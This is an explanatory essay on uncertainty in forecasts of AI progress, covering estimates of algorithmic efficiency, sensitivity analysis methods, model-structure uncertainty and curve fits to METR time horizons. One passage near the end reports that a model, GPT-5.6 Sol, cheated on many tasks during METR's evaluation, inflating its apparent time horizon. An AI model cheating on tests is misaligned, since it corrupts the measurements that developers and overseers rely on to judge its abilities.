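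*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the highest figures, 16 to 60 times a year. For each of several capability levels, it fits a line over time to the compute of models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The median slope gives 16, and a subjectively weighted average gives 60. Its overall judgement for the following year is 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

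The objection to treating the whole spread from 3 to 60 as uncertainty is that these studies measure different things. The 2024 study covers only pretraining. Ho and colleagues measure progress at the frontier of capability, including some gains from later stages of training. MIRI measures catch-up, which is how quickly a developer can reproduce an existing capability with less compute. Developers who are catching up can use distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a stronger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original BERT model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Distillation doesn't help in the same way to build a model more capable than any that exists, so a forecaster of the frontier shouldn't use the catch-up rate.

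The objection is right about the spread, but the uncertainty within each definition is still large. Fitting lines to a handful of models can give absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute, which would imply that compute efficiency grows more than 200 million-fold a year. Across the estimates that Epoch AI reviewed, the error bars run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The review's author estimates about 10-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, but says this estimate might change from day to day.

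On a logarithmic scale, that 80% interval corresponds to a 90% half-width of about 0.9, three times the value in the worked example. If compute keeps its half-width of 0.2, the compute-only range covers only 28% of outcomes. Algorithms would then be more than twice as uncertain as compute, so the range would be too narrow even if the two perfectly offset each other.

Controlled experiments avoid some of the statistical problems, but they give much lower rates. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with the methods and datasets published in each year from 2019 to 2025. At their largest scale, 10^19 FLOP, better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better model designs 3.7-fold. Together, they improved efficiency about 15-fold in six years, or 1.57-fold a year, which is much less than the 44-fold gain from multiplying the separate improvements.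 Patel and Han expect the rate for large models to be higher, partly because some methods help only with more compute or longer texts.

The data result also shows how much depends on the definition of "algorithmic progress". Beren, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, objects that forecasters use the term for whatever progress compute doesn't explain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) roughly breaks down the fall in the cost of matching GPT-2, which was about 600-fold over seven years. Cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, software tuned to particular hardware for 2.5 and better data for 8. On these estimates, algorithmic progress was a factor of 1.3 a year if it includes only learning algorithms, 1.7 if it also includes data, and 1.9 if it includes software tuning as well.

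Unclear definitions can also shift a range without widening it. If chip utilization falls from 60% to 40% after a developer buys more chips, and engineers then restore it to 60%, a forecaster might count the recovery as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. Multiplying that gain by the growth in chips counts it twice and makes every scenario too high.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calculates that if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year until 2030, the largest models could be trained with about 3,000 times more compute than today's. Over the same five years, algorithmic efficiency would grow about 240-fold if it rose threefold each year, and about 7,800-fold if it rose sixfold each year.

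### Does it affect the outcome?

A very uncertain driver can still add little to the width of a range if the outcome barely responds to it, as a count of models above a compute threshold shows. In the variance formula, s1 and s2 therefore stand for each driver's spread multiplied by its effect on the outcome.

Better algorithms do seem to increase capability. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time of the shift to reasoning models. *METR time horizons now 10x year* argues that developers got this progress without increasing compute costs faster than before. Scenarios with the right compute path but the old rate of algorithmic progress would have underestimated capability.

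Some of the gain may still have come from compute spent on running models, which scenarios that vary only training compute leave out. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, but note that these models cost much more to run. A forecaster who included the compute spent on running models would attribute less of the acceleration to algorithms.

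### Do compute and algorithms offset each other?

A shortage of chips gives developers a reason to use them efficiently. Export controls limited the chips available to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which trained its V3 model in about 2.8 million hours of chip time. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that Meta used about 31 million hours, on more powerful chips, for the largest Llama 3.1 model. If slower growth in compute generally led to such savings, r would be negative, and compute-only scenarios would exaggerate the effect of a slowdown.

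Errors can also offset each other because of how researchers estimate the past. In Ho and colleagues' data, frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. They attribute to algorithms whatever part of this rise they don't attribute to compute, so if they overestimate one, they underestimate the other. Forecasters who expect both to continue as before need only the total. But if compute stopped growing, they would need the contribution of algorithms alone, which is between 0.1 and 0.5 units a year. The offset is therefore least useful for scenarios in which compute departs from its trend.

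Gundlach and colleagues provide the main evidence for a positive correlation. They removed improvements such as newer activation functions and optimisers from a small Transformer, one at a time and together, and measured how much more compute it needed. The gains that didn't depend on scale came to less than tenfold in total. They then compared Transformers with LSTMs, the older design, at different sizes. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher level.

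When extrapolated to 2023 compute levels, the gain from switching from LSTMs to Transformers is 352 times. A better balance between model size and training data, which also matters more at large scale, multiplies that gain by 3.7. Smaller improvements bring the total since 2012 to 3,360 times, of which the two larger changes make up 88% on a logarithmic scale. The 2024 study attributed only about a fifth of total progress to the Transformer.

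If this is right, part of what looks like a steady stream of new ideas is one old idea that improves efficiency more as models get larger. That part of the progress stops when compute stops growing. The measured rate also depends on which algorithm is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues find that, for a series of ever larger Transformers with one additional improvement, efficiency grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but relative to ordinary Transformers it is always twice as high and does not grow. A forecaster who applied the 63% rate to a future with flat compute would be far too optimistic.

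The evidence has clear weaknesses. The largest LSTM had about 20 million parameters, and the extrapolation to 2023 covers roughly five orders of magnitude of compute. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the estimated difference in scaling by 25% in either direction, the two large changes still made up most of the total, but the exact multipliers are sensitive to this estimate.

Other evidence on the correlation is mixed. Josephson reviewed the development of several model families and concluded that advances requiring large amounts of compute account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. Even DeepSeek's most important innovations worked best at large scale. Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI takeoff, replied that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though fewer training runs are at the frontier. Josephson answered that leading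 developers' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips. Patel and Han suggest that careful data selection may matter less for large models, which would push the correlation the other way.

None of these studies estimates the correlation r, which would have to be −0.75 to produce the offset in the worked example. Occasional cases like DeepSeek are weak evidence for a correlation that negative, and Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that r is positive.

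### Has the forecaster already widened the range?

A forecaster who knows that algorithms are uncertain may deliberately widen the compute scenarios. In the worked example with independent drivers, this means raising the compute half-width from 0.2 to 0.36, so that compute grows by a factor of between 1.6 and 8.3 a year instead of between 2.3 and 5.7. The final range would then have the right coverage even though no scenario includes algorithms.

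Readers can look for such an allowance by comparing the bounds with what forecasters know about compute. The slow and fast rates in the opening example, 2.5 and 5, are measured trends, so they contain no obvious allowance for anything other than compute.

Deliberate widening also works only while compute is uncertain. Suppose a government caps compute growth at twofold a year and every developer grows exactly that fast. The scenarios then become identical, with effective compute growing sixfold a year if algorithms improve threefold. But algorithmic progress is still uncertain, and with a half-width of 0.3 orders of magnitude, actual growth could range from about threefold to twelvefold a year.

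## Sensitivity analysis: finding which drivers matter

Forecasters can't vary every driver, so they need to know which ones would change the outcome most. *Sensitivity analysis* divides the uncertainty in a model's output among its inputs, while *uncertainty analysis* only measures how large that uncertainty is. In the worked example, the 90% half-widths are 0.2 powers of ten for compute and 0.3 for algorithms. Uncertainty analysis gives a range of 4.7 to 25 times a year for effective compute growth. Sensitivity analysis attributes 0.2²/(0.2² + 0.3²) = 31% of the variance on a logarithmic scale to compute and the other 69% to algorithms, so a forecaster who could vary only one driver should choose algorithms.

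### Moving one input at a time

*One-at-a-time analysis* varies one input while holding the others at their central values. In a typical procedure described on the economics site Pannell Discussions, the analyst chooses low, best-guess and high values for each input, making the range a bit wider than seems necessary. The analyst then runs the model at each input's low and high values in turn. Ten inputs need 21 runs, including one with everything at its best guess. Analysts often show the results as a tornado chart, in which the input with the longest bar has the largest effect.

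In the worked example, varying only compute gives growth of 6.8 to 17 times a year, and varying only algorithms gives 5.4 to 22. This correctly ranks algorithms as the larger source of uncertainty, but even the wider range covers only about 83% of outcomes, too few for a 90% interval, because both drivers can be low or high together. With ten equally uncertain, independent inputs whose effects add up, the widest range would cover only about 40%. Some modellers still use the lowest and highest results of any single change as their uncertainty range. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019), in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, found one-at-a-time uncertainty analysis in 7% of the highly cited papers they reviewed.

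### The unexplored corners

Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, used geometry to show how few combinations of inputs this method explores. Suppose the analyst rescales every input to run from −1/2 to 1/2, with its central value at 0. The possible combinations of two inputs then form a square, those of three form a cube, and those of n form an n-dimensional cube. Since a one-at-a-time analysis never moves more than 1/2 from the centre, all its points lie inside or on the sphere that just touches the cube's faces. That sphere fills this fraction of the cube:

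π^(n/2) / (2^n × Γ(n/2 + 1))

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The sphere (a circle when n is 2) fills 79% of the space for two inputs, 52% for three and about 0.25% for ten. Even inside the sphere, the method tests only points on the n lines that run through the centre parallel to the cube's edges.

The rest of the cube contains the corners, where several inputs are far from their central values at once. If ten inputs are independent and every value in their ranges is equally likely, 99.75% of random draws fall outside the sphere.

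Saltelli (2016) compares this to "total blindness" about what the model does when all its inputs can move. That is too strong for a model in which the inputs' effects add up, because the analyst can calculate the output at any corner from the one-at-a-time results. The geometry shows how much of the space is unexplored, but whether the output there is unexpected depends on how the inputs interact.

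### Sobol indices

*Global sensitivity analysis* varies all inputs at once across their full ranges. Analysts usually do this with a Monte Carlo simulation that draws a new value for every uncertain input in each run. Plotting the output against each input gives a first indication of which inputs matter, since the points usually form a visible pattern if the input is influential and a shapeless cloud if it is not.

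The results depend on both how uncertain each input is and how strongly it affects the output. *Global Sensitivity Analysis. The Primer* (Saltelli, Ratto and colleagues, 2008) illustrates this with a model that doubles four inputs and adds them. A one-unit change in any input has the same effect, but the inputs have standard deviations of 1, 2, 3 and 4, so they account for about 3%, 13%, 30% and 53% of the variance.

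The *Sobol indices*, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, measure these shares for any model. The *first-order index* of an input Xi is

Si = Var(E[Y | Xi]) / Var(Y)

By the law of total variance, this is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the analyst learned the true value of Xi. The *total index* is

Ti = E[Var(Y | X~i)] / Var(Y)

where X~i means every input except Xi. It is the share that would remain, on average, if the analyst learned everything else, so it includes the interactions of Xi with other inputs. An input with a low first-order index and a high total index matters mainly in combination with others. If the total index is close to zero, the analyst can safely hold the input fixed.

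A small model shows the difference:

Y = X1 + X2 + X1·X2

Suppose X1 and X2 are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The three terms are then uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, so Var(Y) = 3. If the analyst learns X1, the expected value of Y is X1, which has a variance of 1. The first-order index of X1 is therefore 1/3, and by symmetry X2 has the same index. The remaining third of the variance comes from the interaction.

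To find the total index of X1, we can write the model as Y = X2 + (1 + X2)·X1. For a known X2, the variance of Y is (1 + X2)², which averages 1 + 1 = 2. Dividing by the total variance of 3 gives X1 a total index of 2/3, and X2 has the same index by symmetry. The two indices add up to 4/3, which is more than 1 because both include the interaction.

A one-at-a-time test at the central values misses the interaction between X1 and X2. With X2 at 0, the model reduces to Y = X1, and with X1 at 0, to Y = X2. An analyst would conclude that raising either input by one unit always raises Y by one unit, and would expect Y = 2 when both inputs are 1. The true value is 3. When X1 is −1, changing X2 has no effect, because Y is always −1.

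This model also describes effective compute if X1 and X2 are the fractional deviations of compute and algorithmic efficiency from their central forecasts, because X1 + X2 + X1·X2 = (1 + X1)(1 + X2) − 1. If both are 50% above their central forecasts, effective compute is 125% above its central forecast. The interaction matters little when the uncertainties are small. With standard deviations of 0.3 instead of 1, it accounts for about 4% of the variance.

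Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which removes the interaction, so the choice of scale can greatly change each driver's share of the variance. In the worked example over four years, with growth rates that are wrong by the same factor every year, compute accounts for 31% of the variance on a logarithmic scale, algorithms for 69% and interactions for none. If the output is instead the multiple of today's effective compute, the shares are about 4%, 27% and 68%. A few runs with very high growth dominate the variance of the multiple, so the logarithmic version is usually more informative about typical outcomes.

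To estimate both indices, analysts usually draw two independent samples of inputs, A and B. For each input, they make a copy of A in which only that input's values come from B. Since A and the copy differ only in that input, comparing their outputs estimates its total index. B and the copy share only that input, so comparing their outputs estimates its first-order index. With 1,000 draws per sample and ten inputs, this takes 1,000 × (10 + 2) = 12,000 runs. A simple forecasting model can finish them in seconds, but a model that takes an hour per run would need 500 days of computing.

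The indices divide the variance among the inputs without overlap only if the inputs are independent. If compute and algorithmic progress are correlated, they share part of the variance, and the analyst has to model the correlation.

### Morris screening

The statistician Max Morris published a method in 1991 that needs fewer model runs. The analyst starts at a random combination of input values, moves one input by a fixed step, and divides the change in output by the size of the step to get an *elementary effect*. From the new point, the analyst moves another input, continues until every input has moved once, and then repeats the process from other random starting points. With ten inputs and ten starting points, this takes 10 × (10 + 1) = 110 runs, less than 1% of the number in the Sobol example.

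The average size of an input's elementary effects, ignoring their signs, measures how important the input is. Their standard deviation measures how much the effect varies between starting points. In the small model, the elementary effect of X1 is 1 + X2. This equals 1 at the central values, but it has a standard deviation of 1 across random starting points. Because the effect of X1 depends on X2, a simple sum of the inputs' separate effects leaves something out.

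The standard deviation doesn't separate interactions between inputs from a curved response to a single input, and the method doesn't give each input's share of the variance. Analysts therefore use the method mainly to discard unimportant inputs before calculating Sobol indices for the rest.

### What modellers do in practice

For their 2019 review, Saltelli and colleagues searched the Scopus database for English-language journal articles from 2012 to 2017 on sensitivity analysis, models and uncertainty. From about 6,000 results, they took the 20 most cited in each of 19 fields. Because some papers appeared in several fields, this left 324 to read, and 280 of these contained a relevant analysis. Of the 280, 41% used global sensitivity analysis, 34% varied one input at a time, and 25% had an unclear method or no sensitivity analysis.

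The share of papers that fell short is given as 42% in the abstract and up to 65% in the conclusion, depending on how one counts the unclear cases. Even if every model that might be linear is linear, the share is over 20%. Only 7% of the papers had a clearly linear model, while 61% had a clearly nonlinear model. The sample does not represent all published work, but the reviewers suspect that less cited papers are worse.

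One-at-a-time analysis is easy to read, because any change in the output must come from the one input that moved, and models crash less often when only one input changes. According to the review, it is adequate for linear models. Forecasts of effective compute are additive on a logarithmic scale, so a tornado chart ranks their drivers correctly. If the drivers are independent and their errors are roughly normal, the analyst can also combine the bars into the full interval, as in the worked example.

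The method is less reliable near a threshold. In Tadepalli's model of AI research, interactions produced 31% of the variance in whether progress kept accelerating. Analysts can partly check for interactions with two extra runs, one with every input high and one with every input low. If the results differ much from the sum of the separate effects, the model isn't additive. A match is only weak evidence that the model is additive, since interactions can cancel out.

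Another, less respectable reason for avoiding global methods is that an honest analysis may produce a range so wide that the client or the modeller doesn't want to publish it.

### An AI example

*Measured from the feed*, a study of AI-generated video, combines a Monte Carlo uncertainty analysis with a one-at-a-time ranking of drivers. In its three scenarios, the number of videos stays at its 2026 level, grows 12.8-fold by 2030 (Reference) or grows 60-fold (Mass adoption). Median emissions are 0.12 million tonnes of CO₂ equivalent in 2026 and 0.07, 9.2 and 43 million tonnes, respectively, in 2030. The band around each median contains the middle 90% of 10,000 Monte Carlo runs.

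Because all the sampled inputs vary at once, the bands include their combined effects. The bands support the conclusion that emissions rise sharply if demand and video quality grow as in the Reference scenario. The bottom of that scenario's 2030 band, 1.7 million tonnes, is about four times the top of the 2026 band.

The bands can't show uncertainty in inputs that every run holds fixed. For 2026, every run uses 24.4 watt-hours of chip energy per video, based partly on one clip from the model Seedance 1.5. Other models in the survey that supplied this figure use between about a third as much energy and almost five times as much. If the whole industry matched either extreme, electricity use in 2026 would be roughly 390 or 2,500 gigawatt-hours, compared with the published band of 477 to 1,161. Neither extreme is likely, but the true uncertainty is probably wider than the band.

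All three scenarios also include the same improvements in software efficiency, which cut the energy needed per video by about 35% by 2030. In a separate test, the researchers varied the rate of improvement from zero to 30% a year. Emissions in the Reference scenario then ranged from 13.7 down to 3.4 million tonnes, a fourfold difference. By comparison, emissions differ by a factor of 4.7 between the Reference and Mass adoption scenarios, where only the number of videos changes. The rate of efficiency improvement therefore matters almost as much as the number of videos.

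Even this test may be too narrow. A 30% yearly cut in energy per video is a 1.4-fold efficiency gain. According to the study, keeping emissions flat would take a cut of about 75% a year, or a fourfold gain, which is beyond any known software improvement. Yet common estimates of algorithmic progress in language models are three- to sixfold a year. These are for the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, so they don't show that video generation will improve as quickly, but they are a reason to test faster rates.

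The one-at-a-time ranking covers only 2026. In that year, varying the carbon intensity of the electricity grid creates 12 times as much spread in emissions as varying the number of videos. But the model's range for 2026 is only 6.2 to 9.5 billion videos, whereas the medians for 2030 run from 7 to 430 billion. Over that range, the number of videos would matter far more. The researchers also warn that the ranking can't show how video numbers, quality and efficiency compound.

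### Drivers outside the model

Sensitivity analysis ranks only the inputs that a model contains, over the ranges that the analyst chose. As Saltelli and colleagues point out in the *Primer*, modellers learn nothing about the importance of variables they keep fixed. In a forecast that varies only compute, compute has a Sobol index of 1 by construction, even if algorithms matter more in reality.

The chosen ranges can also reverse the ranking of drivers. In the worked example, compute accounts for 31% of the variance when the half-width for algorithms is 0.3. Narrowing that half-width to 0.1 raises compute's share to 80%. With a half-width of 0.9, about what the Epoch AI review of algorithmic progress suggests, compute's share falls to 5%. Sobol indices and tornado charts both have this problem, and more Monte Carlo runs don't fix it.

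The *Primer* also offers some support for scenarios with few drivers, because it states that in most analyses a few inputs create nearly all the uncertainty. A forecaster who has tested many inputs and found that two create most of the uncertainty can reasonably build scenarios from those two. But the test can't cover a driver missing from the model, and none of the video model's 32 input variables represents company strategy.

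## Uncertainty about the form of the model

Sensitivity analysis varies a model's inputs, but the model's equations may also be wrong. *Structural uncertainty* is uncertainty about which equations and causal links are right. *Parametric uncertainty* is uncertainty about the numbers that go into a given set of equations. Chance variation is the scatter that would remain even if an analyst knew the right equations and numbers.

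Suppose an analyst fits two curves to five yearly measurements. One doubles every year. The other is an S-curve, 100/(1 + 99/2.1^t), where t is the number of years. It grows almost exponentially at first and then levels off at 100.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 8.3 | 16.2 | | |
| Exponential | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 16.0 | 32 | 1,024 |
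| S-curve | 1.0 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 8.6 | 16.4 | 29 | 94 |

Both curves fit the data equally well, with a root-mean-square error of 0.17, so the fit is no basis for choosing between them. They nearly agree in year 5, but by year 10 the exponential is almost eleven times higher. An analyst who chose the exponential and let the yearly growth factor vary from 1.95 to 2.05 would report a range of about 800 to 1,300 for year 10. Adding chance variation of a few tenths would hardly widen that range, and all of it would be far above the other curve's value of 94.

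### Choosing one model and trusting it

Statisticians often search the data for the best-fitting structure and then calculate an interval as if they had known that structure from the start. Draper argued in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (1995) that such intervals tend to be too narrow because they leave out uncertainty about the structure.

The search can also make noise look like a finding. Draper cites a simulation that tried 114 ways of building a regression on data whose outcome was unrelated to the predictors. The p-value, the probability of getting a fit at least that good by chance, should have averaged 0.5. It averaged less than 0.01 for every strategy that used either of two common automatic methods for selecting predictors.

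The proposed remedy is to keep several structures, give each a probability and average their forecasts. If structure i has probability p_i, mean forecast m_i and variance v_i, and m is the weighted mean of the forecasts, then

total variance = Σ p_i·v_i + Σ p_i·(m_i − m)²

The first sum is the variance within models and the second is the variance between them. This split is the law of total variance again, with the choice of model in place of a driver. In the small example, if each curve has a probability of one half and a standard deviation of 100 in year 10, the variance within models is 10,000 and the variance between them is about 216,000. Not knowing which curve is right therefore accounts for 96% of the total variance. The average forecast is 559, which matches neither curve, so the analyst should publish the separate forecasts too.

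### The price of oil in 1986

In 1980, the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University brought together 43 economists and energy experts to forecast world oil prices. They ran ten leading models under twelve scenarios. In their summary report, they described the reference scenario as a plausible median case but warned readers not to take it as a forecast. Averaging the ten models under that scenario gives a 1986 price of $39 a barrel, with an implied 90% range of $27 to $51, but the actual price was about $13.

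The implied range reflects only the disagreement between models under one scenario. Draper gave the reference scenario a probability of 32% and each of the other eleven 4% or 8%. The forum had not estimated how far prices might differ from each model's forecast, so Draper assumed a standard deviation of 25% of the forecast. The mean rose to $46 and the 90% range widened to $20–$92. Of the total variance of 895, differences between scenarios accounted for 354, differences between models for 363 and prediction error for 178.

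Even the wider forecast put the probability of a price of $14 or less at only 1%. Draper argues that it at least no longer ruled out $13, and that decision makers who saw it would have hedged more. That is reasonable, but the range widened mostly in the wrong direction, with the top rising by $41 and the bottom falling by only $7. More than 60% of the variance between scenarios comes from one scenario, in which OPEC production drops and demand barely responds to price. That scenario has a probability of 4% and a mean price of $121.

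Draper also says that one of the neglected scenarios was fairly close to what happened. Under that scenario, however, the models' average price for 1986 was $29, the lowest of the twelve, so no choice of scenario probabilities could have brought the mean forecast below $29. The original range was too narrow and too high, and averaging corrected only the width.

The paper's other example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986 after rubber seals failed. Engineers expected a launch temperature of 31°F, but none of the 23 earlier flights had launched below 53°F. Draper fitted six models of seal damage, five of which were plausible and gave nearly the same results over the observed temperatures. At 31°F, their estimates of the average probability of seal erosion ranged from 0.54 to 0.97. An earlier analysis with a single model gave a 90% interval of 0.5 to 1, and averaging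 all six models widened it to 0.33 to 1. The launch was too dangerous on either analysis, so structural uncertainty did not change the decision in this case.

### The statisticians' objections

In a comment published with Draper's paper, the statistician David Spiegelhalter gave another example, a health authority's linear projection of gonorrhoea cases in 1995. The central estimate was about −12 per 100,000 people, with a range of −28 to 3. The calculations may have been flawless, but a straight line was the wrong structure because it allowed negative case rates.

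Several commentators agreed that the problem existed but did not accept the proposed remedy. David Cox had chaired the group behind a 1988 report on the spread of AIDS in England and Wales, which showed the results of 11 models and discussed their merits in words. He asked where probabilities for the models would have come from, and suspected "bogus quantification". Draper replied that a government with a fixed budget has to weigh the models somehow, and that officials will do it by intuition if statisticians refuse to help. Cox's own models also relied on assumptions about probability that did not follow from the data.

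John Tukey objected that an average over models depends on how many of each kind the analyst happens to include. If one credible model gives wide limits and the rest give narrow ones, adding more narrow ones shrinks the combined range, even though the wide one may be closest to reality. Tukey preferred to use the most conservative credible model. Draper answered that near-duplicate models should share the weight of a single model, and that no government can plan for the worst case in every area at once.

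Michael Lavine pointed out that more data could make the problem worse. If the shuttle had flown thousands more times above 53°F, the average would have put nearly all its weight on the model that fitted those flights best. Its prediction for 31°F would then have shown almost no uncertainty, even though nobody had data at that temperature. Draper agreed that the set of models should become finer as data accumulate. But someone still has to think of the extra models, and won't get them from data on warm launches.

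Benedikt Pötscher noted that analysts can legitimately choose one model if their interval allows for the search that led to it. Pötscher added that using the data to help set the models' weights repeats the fault that averaging is meant to fix. Draper conceded that this was circular, but thought the circularity milder than in the usual practice of choosing one model. Aart de Vos blamed rigid curves and recommended models whose trend can drift at random, so that their intervals widen realistically as the forecast extends further ahead.

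### Which uncertainty dominates at which distance

Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, measured how the relative sizes of different sources of uncertainty in temperature projections change with the forecast horizon. They took projections from 15 global climate models under three emissions scenarios and divided the variance into three parts: natural fluctuations of the climate, differences between models given the same emissions, and differences between emissions scenarios.

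In the first decade, natural fluctuations account for 40–60% of the uncertainty in most regions. By the fourth decade, differences between models are the largest source of uncertainty almost everywhere and account for more than 70% of the variance at high latitudes. By the ninth decade, the emissions scenario is the largest source over much of the globe, although differences between models still contribute more at high latitudes.

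The three scenarios start in 2000 and give almost the same temperatures until about 2025. A planner who used the spread between them to measure uncertainty for the 2020s would have found hardly any, even though the climate models disagreed and the climate fluctuates naturally. Compute scenarios can have the same fault. In the forecast by Whitfill and colleagues, OpenAI's compute growth slows only from about 2028, so we can learn almost nothing from the two paths about how uncertain AI capability is in 2027.

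The percentages depend on the choice of models and scenarios. Hawkins and Sutton acknowledge that their 15 models probably don't cover the full range consistent with past observations, and that they left out feedbacks from the carbon cycle. They expect better data to change the numbers, but they still expect natural fluctuations and differences between models to be the main sources of uncertainty over the next few decades.

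### The curve through METR's time horizons

METR makes two structural choices when it calculates and extends time horizons. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the first as

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

where t is the length of the task, h is the system's 50% time horizon, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which rises in an S-shape from 0 to 1. METR then fits a straight line to the logarithm of h against release date, which amounts to assuming exponential growth. For systems released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than linear growth or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. It rejected an S-curve because growth showed no sign of slowing, and because small changes in the early data can greatly change the level at which such a curve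 flattens.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to data from 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. They found that the curve's steepest point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential.

That comparison is biased towards the S-curve, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They fitted the S-curve by minimising errors in the time horizon itself, while METR minimised errors in its logarithm. The comparison scores both curves on the horizon itself, which gives most of the weight to the few longest horizons. The S-curve also has an extra parameter and was tested on the same data used to fit it. Ge and colleagues present a plateau as a plausible alternative and do not claim to have ruled out exponential growth.

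They also built a model in which capability is the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning. Reasoning here means the step-by-step working that developers began to train into models in 2024. When one technology levels off, the next can keep overall capability growing almost exponentially for a while. The model's estimate for the steepest point of the reasoning curve was 6 June 2026, and its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026.

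*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) compares four trends using a single statistical method. One is exponential, two can grow faster than exponentially, and one levels off. All four fit METR's newer data about equally well. The table gives the mean date at which the 50% time horizon reaches each length, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Trend | One month | 125 years |
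|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

Draper's formula shows that the choice of curve matters more in more distant forecasts. With equal weights on the three growing trends and roughly normal errors, differences between trends account for about 47% of the variance in the one-month date and 62% in the 125-year date. For the 125-year date, the combined standard deviation is about 17 months, compared with 7 for the exponential alone. This calculation still omits the trend that levels off, because including it would make the average date meaningless.

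A METR researcher objected that the alternatives would fit poorly if the data went back to 2019. Moss refitted the trends to the full series and again found little difference, although no smooth curve captured a visible kink in 2024. The shape of the curve can matter even more in larger models. According to *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon*, replacing a slightly faster-than-exponential curve with an exponential one in the AI Futures Model moves the forecast for superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045.

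### What later measurements have done to the fits

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the figures in METR's data file as of October 2026:

| System | Release | 50% time horizon (hours) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 4.9 | 2.7–10.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 5.9 | 3.3–13.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 12.0 | 5.3–60.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 2026 | 6.4 | 3.9–11.6 |
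| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | 5.7 | 3.1–12.8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Apr 2026 | 17.4 | 8.5–55.1 |

The single S-curve has failed because the whole interval for Mythos Preview's time horizon lies above the level where the curve must flatten. Such a curve levels off at twice its height at the steepest point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the curve must level off at about five hours or less.

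The old exponential, with a doubling time of seven months, also looks too slow. Starting from Opus 4.5, it gives about 7.6 hours for April 2026, just below the interval for Mythos Preview. METR's current fit to systems released since 2023 has a doubling time of 129 days (95% interval 104 to 158) and gives about 10 hours, which is inside the Mythos Preview interval. But that interval extends to 55 hours, so the measurement can't distinguish a fast exponential from a curve that is still getting steeper.

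The product of two S-curves has not been properly tested. Its predictions up to mid-2026 were close to those of the old exponential, so they were probably too low as well, but it predicted a plateau only after that. METR has not published a robust time horizon for any later leading system. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated on many tasks. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures (95% interval 5 to 40 hours), 71 hours if it discarded them (13 to 11,400 hours), and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. In October 2026, METR found that AI progress at Anthropic had accelerated, which is indirect evidence against a plateau.

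The intervals are wide because METR has few tasks that the best systems fail. The Decoder reports in *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before* that only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR's Joel Becker told the journalist Timothy B. Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the original 14.5-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 to 8 or 20 hours. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) concludes that the apparent acceleration may be a statistical artifact.

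The conversion from test results to hours is uncertain too. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates from the data how difficulty for AI rises with the time people need. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading systems crossed most of that easier range between March 2023, when GPT-4 reached 4 minutes, and December 2024, when o1 reached 40. Some of the speed-up around 2024 could therefore come from the time scale, although Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend.

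Estimates at 80% reliability depend even more on the method. For one recent system, METR's method gave 42 minutes and Moss's gave 5 minutes. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got results about twice as high as METR's. Part of the gap may come from tasks whose length METR had to estimate because nobody had completed them under timed conditions.

### Does averaging over models help?

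In the discussion of Draper's paper, David Madigan reported that on most of the data sets his group had analysed, model averaging predicted new data better than any single model an analyst might reasonably have chosen. Extrapolation is harder, because models that fit the past equally well often give different forecasts.

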